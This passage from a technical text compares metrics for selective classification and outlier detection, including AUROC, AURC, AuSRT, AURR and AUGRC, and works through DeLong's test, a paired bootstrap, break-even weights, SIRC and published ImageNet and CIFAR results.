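DeLong and colleagues removed the assumption in 1988 by measuring the variation directly. For each of the n ID inputs, their method computes the fraction of outliers it outranks, and for each of the m outliers, the fraction of ID inputs that outrank it. Ties count as one half. The average of either set of fractions is the AUROC. The squared standard error is the variance of the ID fractions divided by n plus the variance of the outlier fractions divided by m.

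| Score A | Fractions | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.068 |
| Outliers | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.76 | 0.068 |

The standard error is √(0.068/5 + 0.068/5) = 0.165, close to the 0.160 from the Hanley–McNeil formula.

To compare two scores on the same test set, the method subtracts one score's fraction from the other's for each input and applies the same calculation to the differences. Score B's fractions are all 1, so the differences between B and A have a mean of 0.24 and the same variances as above. The difference in AUROC is 0.24/0.165 = 1.46 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. Ten inputs are too few to establish that B separates outliers better than A, or to justify the normal approximation used to compute the p-value.

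Pairing helps most when the two scores agree on most inputs. Suppose two methods have AUROCs of 0.720 and 0.724 on the large test set, each with a standard error of 0.0017. In an unpaired test, the difference is 1.7 standard errors, which is inconclusive. If the two estimates have correlation 0.9, a paired test reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.0007, and the difference is more than five standard errors. The three best scores in *ShiftGuard* have failure AUROCs of 0.9230, 0.9233 and 0.9235. Their separate standard errors are at least six times as large as these gaps, so only a paired comparison could tell them apart.

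The approach extends to several scores. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025), which studies a measure related to AUROC and rank correlation, shows that the estimates for several predictors of one outcome approach a joint normal distribution as the test set grows, and estimates their covariances from the data. Comparing all pairs of n inputs takes on the order of n² steps per predictor, but a data structure for running counts reduces this to n log n. For 94,000 inputs, this means a few million steps instead of billions.

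### Errors in AuSRT

AuSRT needs two samples, one of ID inputs with their labels and one of outliers. Both contribute error, and the smaller sample often contributes most of it. At α = 0.5, half of the uncertainty in AUROC passes into AuSRT. With an AUROC of 0.72 and 200 outliers, AuSRT has a standard error of at least about 0.007, however many ID inputs the test set has.

The calculation adds a bias of its own because it uses the same data to find the lowest SCOD risk for each required TPR and to measure that risk. A threshold can have the lowest measured risk because its true risk is low or because of chance variation in the sample. Suppose two thresholds both have a true SCOD risk of 0.200, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.010. The lower of the two measurements is 0.194 on average. With ten such thresholds, the lowest would be 0.185 on average.

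Real thresholds are less independent because neighbouring ones accept nearly the same inputs, so the bias is usually much smaller. In the ImageNet results of Franc and colleagues, leaving out the minimum made almost no difference for most scores. The change was larger for ASH and about the same on all five outlier sets, but it might not recur on new data, because all five comparisons use the same ID images and a chance cluster of errors among them would affect every comparison.

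A developer can check the size of the bias by splitting both samples in half, choosing the best threshold for each required TPR on one half, measuring the SCOD risk at that threshold on the other, and then swapping the halves. This estimate tends to be too high, because a threshold chosen on limited data is rarely the best one, while the usual calculation tends to be too low. If the two estimates nearly agree, the bias from minimising is negligible. If they differ by more than the gap between two methods, AuSRT without the minimum is safer for comparing the methods, since it involves no selection.

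### A paired bootstrap for comparing two methods

No simple formula covers the standard error of all three areas, but the bootstrap does. It imitates the drawing of new test sets by drawing inputs from the existing one with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. To compare two methods:

1. Save one row per test input with its group (ID or outlier), the score from each method and, for ID inputs, the loss. If the methods use different classifiers, save a loss for each.
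2. Draw n rows at random with replacement from the n ID rows, and m rows from the m outlier rows. Drawing from the groups separately keeps their sizes fixed.
3. Compute the metric for both methods on these same rows, repeating every step, including the ranking, the rule for ties and, for AuSRT, the minimum. Record the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the differences and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval, next to the difference on the original test set.

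Using the same rows for both methods matters for the same reason as in DeLong's test. A resample with many hard images raises both AURCs, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that shared variation. To run faster, a program can sort the inputs once per method and store each resample as a count of copies of each input.

The running example is small enough to work out exactly. Suppose both scores rank the three correct inputs in the same order, and the error B ranks second is the one A ranks fourth. The AURCs then differ only in resamples that contain this error and at least one of the two correct inputs B ranks below it. This happens in 60% of resamples, and A is better in all of them. The AURCs are equal in the other 40%, so the interval for the difference starts at 0. For AUROC, B is better in 94% of resamples and the two are equal in the rest, so that interval also includes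 0. A test set of this size could not justify choosing either score.

The procedure needs adjusting if the inputs are not independent. For example, if a test set has several cell images from each patient, step 2 should draw patients and take all of their images, because otherwise the interval will be too narrow. Comparisons among many methods need a stricter threshold. Fourteen methods form 91 pairs, so even if all were equally good, about 4 or 5 of the 95% intervals for their differences would exclude 0 by chance. Resampling can also be used to test how stable a whole ranking is, as Traub and colleagues did for AURC and AUGRC.

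Resampling the test inputs leaves out the variation that comes from retraining a network or rerunning a language model. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* uses 1,000 resamples of the test problems and states this limit. The study it reproduces shows how large this variation can be. Its headline result was that answers accepted by the flag were 21.9 percentage points more accurate than the others, but three further runs with different random seeds gave differences of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points. When a claim is about a training method or a way of prompting, rather than one fixed set of predictions, the researcher should repeat the whole run several times and also report how the difference varies between runs.

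## Tracing why the three metrics rank methods differently

Score A has the lower AuSRT at α = 0.25 and score B has the lower AuSRT at α = 0.5, so the two must tie at some α in between. The AURC and AUROC of the two methods determine that value, which shows how heavily outliers must be weighted before the better outlier detector becomes the better choice overall.

### The break-even α

Without the minimum in step 4, AuSRT is a weighted average of AURC and 1 − AUROC. Plotted against α, it is a straight line from AURC at α = 0 to 1 − AUROC at α = 1. Score A's line rises from 0.130 to 0.240, while score B's falls from 0.297 to 0.

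Suppose the first method has the lower AURC and the second has the higher AUROC, and call the two differences the AURC gap and the AUROC gap. The lines cross where the weighted advantages are equal:

(1 − α) · AURC gap = α · AUROC gap

break-even α = AURC gap / (AURC gap + AUROC gap)

For A and B this is α = 0.167 / (0.167 + 0.240) = 0.41. Score A has the lower AuSRT when α is below 0.41, and score B does when α is above it. At α = 0.5 the weights are equal, so the method with the larger gap in its favour has the lower AuSRT. If one method is better on both metrics, the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, and that method has the lower AuSRT at every α.

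Taking the minimum in step 4 can move the tie. In B's ranking, the misclassified input in second place causes a bump in the risk curve, which the minimum removes. B's average selective risk falls from 0.297 to 0.230, while A's stays at 0.130. The tie is then at α = 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.240) = 0.29. For any α between 0.29 and 0.41, the winner depends on whether the code takes the minimum.

### Four scores on ImageNet

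Franc and colleagues published all three areas for many scores on one ResNet-50 classifier, so their results show how often the curves of real methods cross. Four of the scores, MSP, ASH, GradNorm and ReAct, are enough to show the pattern. ReAct caps unusually large activations in the last hidden layer before scoring, and GradNorm in effect multiplies a softmax term by the size of that layer's activations.

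The values are percentages, and AuSRT uses α = 0.5. NINCO's images resemble the ImageNet classes more closely than iNaturalist's plants do.

| Score | AURC | AUROC, NINCO | AuSRT, NINCO | AUROC, iNaturalist | AuSRT, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 6.95 | 79.95 | 13.50 | 88.40 | 9.27 |
| ASH | 11.32 | 83.44 | 13.75 | 97.06 | 6.94 |
| ReAct | 10.79 | 81.72 | 14.53 | 96.34 | 7.22 |
| GradNorm | 19.79 | 74.01 | 22.88 | 93.89 | 12.95 |

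MSP has by far the best AURC. ASH is 4.37 points worse for every outlier set, because AURC is computed without outliers. On NINCO, ASH leads MSP by only 3.49 points of AUROC, so MSP has the better AuSRT. On iNaturalist, that lead grows to 8.66 points, and ASH has the better AuSRT. GradNorm also beats MSP on AUROC there, by 5.49 points, but its AURC is 12.84 points worse and its AuSRT is clearly worse.

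The next table gives the α above which each score overtakes MSP. "None" means that MSP is better on both AURC and AUROC.

| Outlier set | ASH | ReAct | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 0.85 | 0.81 | none |
| NINCO | 0.56 | 0.68 | none |
| OpenImage-O | 0.34 | 0.35 | none |
| iNaturalist | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Textures | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

ASH's break-even α ranges from 0.23 to 0.85 across the five outlier sets, with the same classifier, ID images and two scores. A user who sets α = 0.5 should prefer MSP if the outliers resemble SSB-Hard or NINCO, and ASH if they resemble the other three sets. The minimum in step 4 helps ASH slightly by lowering its break-even values by about 0.01 to 0.02.

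The break-even α for SSB-Hard is the least certain, because ASH leads by only 0.79 points of AUROC and each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.17 points. Assuming independent errors, which overstates the uncertainty, the 95% interval is about 0.3 to 1.3 points for the lead and about 0.78 to 0.93 for the break-even α. MSP remains the better choice at α = 0.5 throughout this range.

On NINCO, ReAct has the second-best AURC and the second-best AUROC of the four scores, but it isn't the best choice at any α. It overtakes MSP at α = 0.68, where ASH is already better than both. A method that ranks between two others on both metrics is the best choice at some α only if its line passes below the point where theirs cross.

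AUROC can be a poor measure of performance on the joint task. On OpenImage-O, GradNorm and MSP have nearly equal AUROCs of 84.82% and 84.85%, but their AuSRT values are 17.48% and 11.04%. The whole difference comes from how the two scores rank the classifier's errors.

A developer who expects several kinds of outlier has to decide how to weight them. If the five sets count equally, ASH leads MSP by 7.2 points of AUROC on average, and its break-even α is 0.38. If all the outlier images go into one pool, which SSB-Hard dominates, the lead shrinks to 4.2 points and the break-even α rises to 0.51. At α = 0.5, ASH is therefore comfortably ahead of MSP when the sets count equally, but almost level with it when the images are pooled.

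### When AuSRT follows AUROC

On CIFAR-10, AuSRT mostly agrees with AUROC because the classifier makes few errors, so even a poor ranking of them raises AURC only slightly. Seven of the nine scores that Franc and colleagues compared have an AURC between 0.56% and 1.23%. If one of these seven has an AUROC more than 0.67 points higher than another's, it also has the better AuSRT at α = 0.5.

The table shows four of the methods, with handwritten digits from MNIST as outliers. ODIN rescales the raw outputs and slightly alters the input before taking the softmax. KNN measures how far an image's internal representation is from those of the nearest training images. Residual bases its score on unusual directions in the internal representation, and ViM combines that score with the network's raw outputs.

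| Score | AURC | AUROC | AuSRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 1.23 | 95.24 | 3.00 |
| ViM | 0.79 | 94.76 | 3.02 |
| KNN | 0.56 | 94.26 | 3.15 |
| MSP | 0.60 | 92.63 | 3.98 |

ODIN has twice MSP's AURC but still has the best AuSRT of all nine scores. Its AURC is only 0.63 points worse than MSP's, while its AUROC is 2.61 points better, so it overtakes MSP at α = 0.19. Its AuSRT lead over ViM is too small to be meaningful, since ODIN's AuSRT had a standard deviation of 0.91 points over three runs.

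The score with the best AUROC also had the best AuSRT on all six outlier sets for CIFAR-10. Below first place, the two metrics ordered scores differently only when their AUROCs were nearly equal. On a benchmark like this, reporting AuSRT at α = 0.5 adds little to reporting AUROC. With a smaller α, the comparison would again depend on how the scores rank errors.

If the classifier improves while the scores and outliers stay the same, AuSRT tends to agree more with AUROC, because a lower error rate leaves less room for the scores to differ on AURC. This can happen even if the user's priorities have not changed.

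### Misclassified inputs ranked behind outliers

The gaps show where two methods tie but not why a score's AUROC is low. A score's AUROC falls whenever an outlier ranks ahead of an ID input, even one the classifier gets wrong. Score A's ranking, c c o c o w o w o o, loses six of its 25 pairs. The outlier in position 3 ranks ahead of one correctly classified input and two misclassified ones, the outlier in position 5 ahead of two misclassified inputs, and the outlier in position 7 ahead of one. Five of the six lost pairs involve a misclassified input.

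AUROC splits accordingly. With r for the classifier's error rate,

AUROC = (1 − r) · P(c ahead of o) + r · P(w ahead of o)

For score A, the two probabilities are 14/15 and 5/10, so their weighted sum is 0.6 · 0.933 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.76. The second probability doesn't matter if the aim is to give only correct answers, because the system should then reject both w and o.

The ranking reverses when we count only the pairs that matter for this aim. Of the 21 pairs of one c and one input that should be rejected, A misorders one and B misorders two, because B places a misclassified input ahead of two correct ones.

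AuSRT also penalizes a score for rejecting misclassified ID inputs. If score A is improved so that it rejects both errors before anything else, the order becomes c c o c o o o o w w. AURC stays at 0.130, and every correct prediction keeps its place relative to the outliers. But AUROC worsens from 0.76 to 0.56, and AuSRT at α = 0.5 worsens from 0.185 to 0.285, because of the constraint on TPR. A TPR of 0.8 requires accepting four of the five ID inputs, and only three of them are correct, so at least one error must be accepted. In the new order, that also means accepting all five outliers.

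Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the TPR requirement. If a service has promised to process 90% of ordinary cases automatically, each rejected ID input counts against that promise, whether or not the classifier would have labeled it correctly. If the requirement exists only to stop the selector from withholding correct answers, it should count only correct predictions.

#### Measuring recall over correct predictions

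Xia and Bouganis took the second view. They plot risk against recall, the fraction of correct predictions that the selector accepts, and measure the area under this risk-recall curve (AURR). The risk is the average loss over all accepted inputs, with a loss of β for each error and 1 − β for each outlier.

In the example, the third correct input ranks fourth under both scores. Accepting it means also accepting one outlier under score A and one error under score B. The table gives the risk at each level of recall for β = 0.5.

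| Correct inputs accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average (AURR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| Score B | 0 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.097 |

A is better here, although B has a better AuSRT at the equal weighting α = 0.5. The two scores tie on AURR at β = 0.3, so B is better only when an accepted outlier is more than 7/3 times as harmful as an accepted error.

Unlike AuSRT, AURR depends on the share of outliers. With ten copies of each outlier, score A would accept ten outliers before its third correct input, and the tie would move to β = 0.57, so B would win at β = 0.5. AURR also ignores the classifier's accuracy, so a classifier with a single correct prediction has a perfect AURR if the score ranks that prediction first. Xia and Bouganis therefore use AURR only to compare scores on the same classifier.

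#### How an outlier detector can improve for the wrong reason

Xia and Bouganis describe two ways in which a new score can beat MSP at outlier detection. It can move the outliers further from the correct predictions, which also helps the joint task. Or it can move the misclassified ID inputs closer to the correct ones, which improves AUROC but makes the joint task harder.

The tests used three kinds of network, each trained five times on ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, which misclassified 19% of the ID images. Both columns show AUROC in percent, with correctly classified inputs as the positive class. The Energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the network's raw outputs.

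| Score | Correct against misclassified | Correct against outliers, mean of nine sets |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Energy | 82.1 | 92.1 |
| ViM | 80.6 | 92.3 |
| GradNorm | 60.2 | 85.2 |

Energy and ViM are about one point better than MSP at separating outliers from correct predictions, but eight to ten points worse at separating errors from correct predictions. GradNorm is worse than MSP at both. This is probably because these scores move away from the softmax output and lose some of its information about whether the prediction is right.

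On the iNaturalist images, Energy and MSP separate outliers from correct predictions almost equally well, with AUROCs of 94.1% and 94.2%. Energy is still the better outlier detector on this set because it ranks misclassified ID images higher, closer to the correct ones. This ranking improves its outlier detection score, but it also gives users more wrong answers.

Averages over outlier sets can also hide large differences between the sets. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, ViM accepted 0.3% of random-noise images and MSP accepted 57%. On iNaturalist's plant images, ViM accepted 57% and MSP 33%. A paper that tested only on noise would therefore disagree with one that tested only on plants about which method is better.

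Xia and Bouganis also varied the costs and the share of outliers. MSP was best when errors on ID inputs made up most of the risk, but other scores overtook it as outliers became more common or more costly. Energy and ViM did much better than MSP on outliers that look very different from the training images once outliers were common, but they did worse than MSP at every setting on outliers that resemble the training images.

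### Combining scores without losing the ranking of errors

If a developer wants to improve outlier detection without harming the ranking of errors, the obvious step is to keep MSP and add a second score. SIRC, the combination that Xia and Bouganis propose, does this with the formula

SIRC score = −(1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−b · (S − a)))

S is a second score, such as the total size of the activations in the last hidden layer, that is lower for outliers. The parameter a is the mean of S on ID data minus three standard deviations, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. Both can be set without outlier data.

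With these settings, SIRC multiplies an input's 1 − MSP by 1 + exp(t − 3), where t is the number of standard deviations its S is below the ID mean. For a typical input (t = 0) the factor is 1.05, so SIRC orders typical inputs almost exactly as MSP does. At t = 3 the factor is 2, and at t = 5 it is 8.4. An input with an MSP of 0.99 and an S five standard deviations below the mean therefore ranks the same as a typical input with an MSP of 0.92.

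For ResNet-50, SIRC with MSP and activation size gave 90.3% in the first column of the table above and 91.5% in the second. SIRC with softmax entropy and Residual gave 90.1% and 93.4%. Both gain on outliers and lose almost nothing on errors. A poor second score also does SIRC little harm. On colonoscopy video frames, Residual alone ranked outliers above correct predictions more often than not. ViM, which includes Residual, accepted 45% of these frames at 95% recall, against 14% for Energy alone. SIRC with entropy and Residual accepted 18%, almost the same as entropy alone.

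#### SIRC against the weighted sum

Franc and colleagues compared SIRC with the weighted sum from their theorem at five values of α. Both combine 1 − MSP with the likelihood ratio that their POSCOD method estimates. The table shows AuSRT in percent on NINCO. The MSP row is calculated from its AURC and AUROC.

| α | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 8.26 | 10.23 | 13.50 | 16.78 | 18.74 |
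| SIRC | 8.10 | 9.81 | 12.67 | 15.53 | 17.24 |
| Weighted sum | 8.32 | 7.78 | 7.44 | 7.66 | 8.39 |

SIRC is ahead at α = 0.1, and the sum is ahead from 0.25 on. The lead changes hands soon after 0.1.

SIRC's settings do not depend on α, so its ranking stays the same and its AuSRT changes linearly with α. Extending the line to α = 0 gives an AURC of 6.96%, against 6.95% for MSP. Extending it to α = 1 gives an AUROC of 81.6%, against 79.95% for MSP. The other four outlier sets also give an AURC of 6.96% or 6.97%, so SIRC barely changes MSP's ranking of errors on any of the sets. As a result, SIRC does about as well as MSP when α is small, but its possible gains are limited when α is large.

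The sum's weight grows with α, so its ranking changes from column to column and it can do much better than SIRC when outliers matter. But at α = 0.1 it is slightly worse than MSP on NINCO. Errors in the estimated likelihood ratio could explain this, as could using one weight for the whole curve, because the theorem assumes the true ratio and a single required TPR. The sum and SIRC are level on SSB-Hard at α = 0.1, and the sum is ahead in every column on the remaining three sets.

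The results change when both combinations use existing outlier scores instead of the learned ratio. With MSP and ASH at their default settings, SIRC has the better AuSRT at α = 0.5 on SSB-Hard and NINCO, where MSP beats ASH, and the sum has the better AuSRT on the other three sets, where ASH beats MSP. The difference between the two formulas probably mostly reflects the difference between MSP and ASH, because the default sum stays close to ASH (on NINCO its AuSRT is 13.47%, against 13.75% for ASH), while SIRC leans towards MSP.

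Franc and colleagues also tuned both combinations on the test data. With MSP and ASH, the tuned versions differ by at most 0.18 points on each of the five sets. A large difference between two ways of combining the same scores may therefore come from their default settings. A developer who has example outliers should tune the weights before choosing between the formulas.

### Failure detection beyond new classes

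The misclassified inputs that AUROC mishandles become more common when the data change in ways that keep the labels valid. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) introduces the FD-Shifts benchmark to address this problem. It compares scores from separate research fields on ordinary test data, corrupted images, unfamiliar subclasses of known classes (such as a kind of ape missing from the training data) and entirely new classes. Outlier detection usually covers only the last case.

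Jaeger and colleagues argue that the outlier label is a poor substitute for developers' stated goal of catching the classifier's failures. People can disagree about whether a blurred photograph of a known animal is an outlier, but the photograph has a correct label, so the classifier's answer can be checked against it. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main metric for all these fields.

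The table shows AURC in percent for a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100. This type of network processes an image as a sequence of patches. The Mahalanobis score measures how far the network's representation of an image lies from those of the training classes, and had recently achieved the best results in outlier detection.

| Test data | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.42 | 2.14 |
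| Unfamiliar subclasses | 7.00 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted images | 6.90 | 8.34 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

Mahalanobis does worse than MSP wherever the images still belong to a known class, and its AURC on unfamiliar subclasses is more than twice as high. It does better on two of the three sets of new classes. Across all data sets, Jaeger and colleagues found that MSP, or its average over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off, was best or close to best except on new classes. They conclude that no method from the literature beat this simple baseline over a realistic range of failures.

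#### What the AURC on new classes includes

When evaluating on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues count every outlier as an error and remove misclassified ID inputs before computing AURC. They do this to focus on new classes while avoiding AUROC's reward for scores that retain errors.

Removing the misclassified inputs can change which score has the better AURC. In the running example, the AURC over all ten inputs, with both w and o as errors, is 0.405 for score A and 0.455 for score B. Removing the two w leaves c c o c o o o o for A and c c c o o o o o for B, with AURCs of 0.335 and 0.293. B now has the lower AURC because the misclassified input that it ranked second is gone. Readers should therefore combine the rows for new classes with those for ordinary test data before drawing conclusions about a system that will receive both.

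#### Rounding and changes to the classifier

Numerical precision can also change rankings for reasons that have little to do with the quality of a score. Softmax values rounded to exactly 1 create ties among the most confident predictions. For the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of predictions at the usual 32-bit precision. Computing the softmax at 64-bit precision lowered the AURC of MSP from 0.348% to 0.095%. Mahalanobis has an AURC of 0.148% on the same data, so MSP ranks behind it at 32 bits but ahead of it at 64. Jaeger and colleagues recommend 64-bit precision, or dividing the raw outputs by a constant before the softmax.

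The second cause of disagreement is that some methods change the classifier as well as the score. ConfidNet trains an additional network to predict the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. It has a better failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than the average of MSP over 50 runs. But the averaged MSP has a better AURC on both datasets (6.70% against 7.27% on CIFAR-100), because the random switching during training makes its classifier more accurate. Failure AUROC doesn't reflect this gain because it is computed on each method's own errors, so preventing errors does not in itself raise it.

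Accuracy does not explain every such case. In Li and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, CutMix training was slightly more accurate than ordinary training (77.8% against 77.3%) and had the better AUROC, but its AURC was worse because it ranked errors badly. Ordinary training had the better DS-AURC, their joint metric, for most outlier scores, but CutMix did better on distant outliers when KNN was the outlier score (0.312 against 0.335).

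#### Later tests of the MSP baseline

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) used the same setting as Jaeger and colleagues, in which a score should accept correct predictions on familiar and altered images and reject failures of every kind, and also found outlier-detection methods poorly suited to it. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), which concerns classifiers that combine several types of input, states the same conclusion but takes it from three earlier studies, so it adds no independent evidence.

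In a larger test, Li and colleagues computed AURC on mixtures of ID inputs and outliers, counting accepted outliers as errors. The table shows some of their results for a transformer on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Near outliers, unlike far ones, resemble the training classes. The SIRC version combines MSP with activation size.

| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
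|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.241 | 0.098 | 0.203 | 0.368 |
| SIRC | 0.245 | 0.102 | 0.199 | 0.355 |
| ReAct | 0.291 | 0.132 | 0.214 | 0.336 |
| GradNorm | 0.532 | 0.454 | 0.322 | 0.519 |

For ImageNet, MSP was the best score on near outliers, and the only score that beat it on far outliers was one that compares the network's output with the typical output for each class. On CIFAR-100, several scores beat MSP on far outliers, and ReAct did best. SIRC improved on MSP there but was slightly worse on ImageNet, so its gains on the convolutional networks that Xia and Bouganis tested do not carry over to every architecture. Li and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise AUROC on validation data, which may have worsened the outlier scores' AURC.

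*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested another alternative to MSP. Its score checks whether the predicted label and confidence stay the same after six mild changes to an image, such as a small rotation or blur. Across 201 evaluations, the score was worse than MSP at detecting errors on clean images in every model family. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its failure AUROC was 0.057 lower than MSP's, and it required 8 to 15 times as much computation.

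Testing whether a change to the image alters the predicted label adds little information about errors beyond the original output. The label can change only if the margin, the difference between the two largest raw outputs, is at most √2 times the distance the change moves the outputs. The original output already contains the margin. The distance could add information, but among images with similar margins it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

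The exception is inputs that distort the confidence itself. When Kalita and Singh made small, deliberately misleading changes to images, the consistency score separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83. MSP had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than random, because the attacked images often received higher confidence than the clean ones. MSP was therefore better at finding ordinary errors but worse at finding manipulated inputs, and a developer who expects both has to decide how to weight them, as with MSP and ASH.

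## Checking whether a few confident errors decide the AURC ranking

AURC gaps between methods vary greatly. On ImageNet, ASH's AURC is 4.37 points worse than MSP's. On CIFAR-10, KNN's AURC is only 0.04 points better than MSP's (0.56% against 0.60%), and a single image can cause a gap that small. AURC uses only ID inputs, so this section considers only the classifier's errors on ID data.

### How much one error adds

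An error ranked first by confidence has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.58. With n = 10,000 test inputs, the weight is 9.8, so the error adds 9.8/10,000, or about 0.001, to AURC. MSP's AURC on CIFAR-10 is 0.006, so one such error would make up about a sixth of it. An error halfway down the ranking has a weight of 0.69, so about 14 of them add as much to AURC as one error in first place.

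One can therefore check any published gap by multiplying the difference in AURC by the number of ID test inputs and comparing the result with the weight of a first-place error. For KNN and MSP, the product is 0.0004 · 10,000 = 4, less than half the first-place weight of 9.8. If MSP ranked one misclassified image first and KNN ranked it near the bottom, that difference alone would be more than enough to produce the gap.

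A handful of images cannot have decided the comparison between MSP and ASH on 45,000 ImageNet images, where the product is about 1,970. The top k places have a combined weight of roughly k · (ln(n/k) + 1), so this gap would require about 330 extra errors even if all of them were at the very top.

### Failure AUROC

Failure AUROC is the probability that a correctly classified input ranks ahead of a misclassified one. We compute it by counting pairs, as for the outlier AUROC, but each pair contains one correctly classified and one misclassified ID input.

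The running example has 3 · 2 = 6 such pairs. Score A's order, c c c w w, ranks the correct input first in all six, so its failure AUROC is 1.00. Score B's order, c w c c w, does so in four, because the error in second place is ahead of two correct inputs, so its failure AUROC is 0.67.

Failure AUROC and AURC can rank two confidence scores for the same classifier differently because they weight the same ranking mistake differently. Swapping an error with the correct input just below it puts one more pair in the right order, which raises failure AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. The same swap lowers AURC by 1/(n · j), where j is the error's position before the swap. One swap at the top changes AURC about as much as 1,000 swaps around position 1,000.

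When the classifiers differ, AURC also reflects their accuracy, which failure AUROC ignores.

### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC as a metric that includes accuracy, as AURC does, but treats all misordered pairs alike. They replace selective risk with generalized risk, which divides by all inputs instead of the accepted ones:

generalized risk(τ) = (accepted errors) / (all ID inputs)

This equals selective risk times coverage. The table shows it for the example.

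| Accepted inputs (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area (AUGRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Score B | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The areas are those under the straight lines joining the points. The curve can start at zero coverage because a selector that accepts nothing has a generalized risk of 0, whereas its selective risk is undefined.

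Traub and colleagues argue that selective risk suits a fixed threshold, but that a developer comparing methods should measure how likely a random input is to cause a silent failure, an error that the selector accepts. AUGRC averages this probability over all coverages.

#### The link to failure AUROC

With 0/1 loss, AUGRC depends only on accuracy (acc) and failure AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

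The formula follows from drawing two random inputs and placing the threshold at the second one, which makes every coverage equally likely. AUGRC is then the probability that the first input is misclassified and ranks ahead of the second.

- With probability (1 − acc)², both inputs are errors, and the first ranks higher half of the time.
- With probability acc · (1 − acc), the first is an error and the second is correct. The error then ranks higher with probability 1 − failure AUROC.

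For score A, the formula gives 0 + 0.16/2 = 0.08. For score B, it gives 0.33 · 0.6 · 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.16, as in the table. Traub and colleagues also describe AUGRC as the probability that two random inputs are both errors, or that one is an error and ranks above the other, which is correct. But that probability is twice AUGRC, because either input can be the error.

A perfect confidence score has an AUGRC of (1 − acc)²/2, and an uninformative one has (1 − acc)/2. In the example, these are 0.08 and 0.20. Raising accuracy or failure AUROC while keeping the other fixed always lowers AUGRC.

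If two scores share a classifier, acc is the same for both, so AUGRC always ranks them in the same order as failure AUROC. Reporting both metrics for several scores on one classifier therefore gives only one comparison of their ranking quality.

#### Computing it on a test set

Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, gives the contribution of an error in position j to the area as (n − j + 1/2)/n² when straight lines join the points. If several inputs have the same score, each gets the average weight of the positions they share.

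Averaging the n values of generalized risk, instead of joining them with straight lines, adds (1 − acc)/(2n) to the result and gives the SELE score. The extra term is the same for every score on one classifier, but it can change a close comparison between classifiers with different error rates, especially on small test sets. Traub and colleagues' appendix gives an error at position t a weight of (N − t − 1)/N² in this version. The weight should be (N − t + 1)/N², since the printed formula makes it negative for an error in last place.

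The next table compares the weights with 10,000 inputs. Dividing a weight by 10,000 gives what the error adds to the metric.

| Position of the error | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in AURC | 9.79 | 6.96 | 4.61 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Weight in AUGRC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The two weights are nearly equal for errors that the score ranks near the bottom, where most errors should be, but they differ by a factor of almost ten for errors at the very top.

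### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

- It should reflect both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score ranks its errors.
- It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- Its measure of ranking should have a simple meaning, like the pair count behind AUROC.
- It should work with any confidence score, including scores that are not probabilities.
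- It should work with other losses than 0/1 loss.

By their assessment, only AUGRC meets all five criteria. AURC fails on steady improvement and simple meaning. Failure AUROC ignores accuracy and works only with 0/1 loss.

Their toy case has three scores that each rank 20 predictions. The rankings below were built similarly to show the effect in numbers.

| Ranking | Positions of the errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
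|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.195 | 0.060 |
| Second | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| Third | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.125 | 0.094 |

The first two rankings have the same accuracy and failure AUROC, but the second has less than half the AURC. The third has lower accuracy and a lower failure AUROC than the first, but a better AURC. The first ranking has the worst AURC because of the error in first place, which alone contributes 0.180 of its 0.195.

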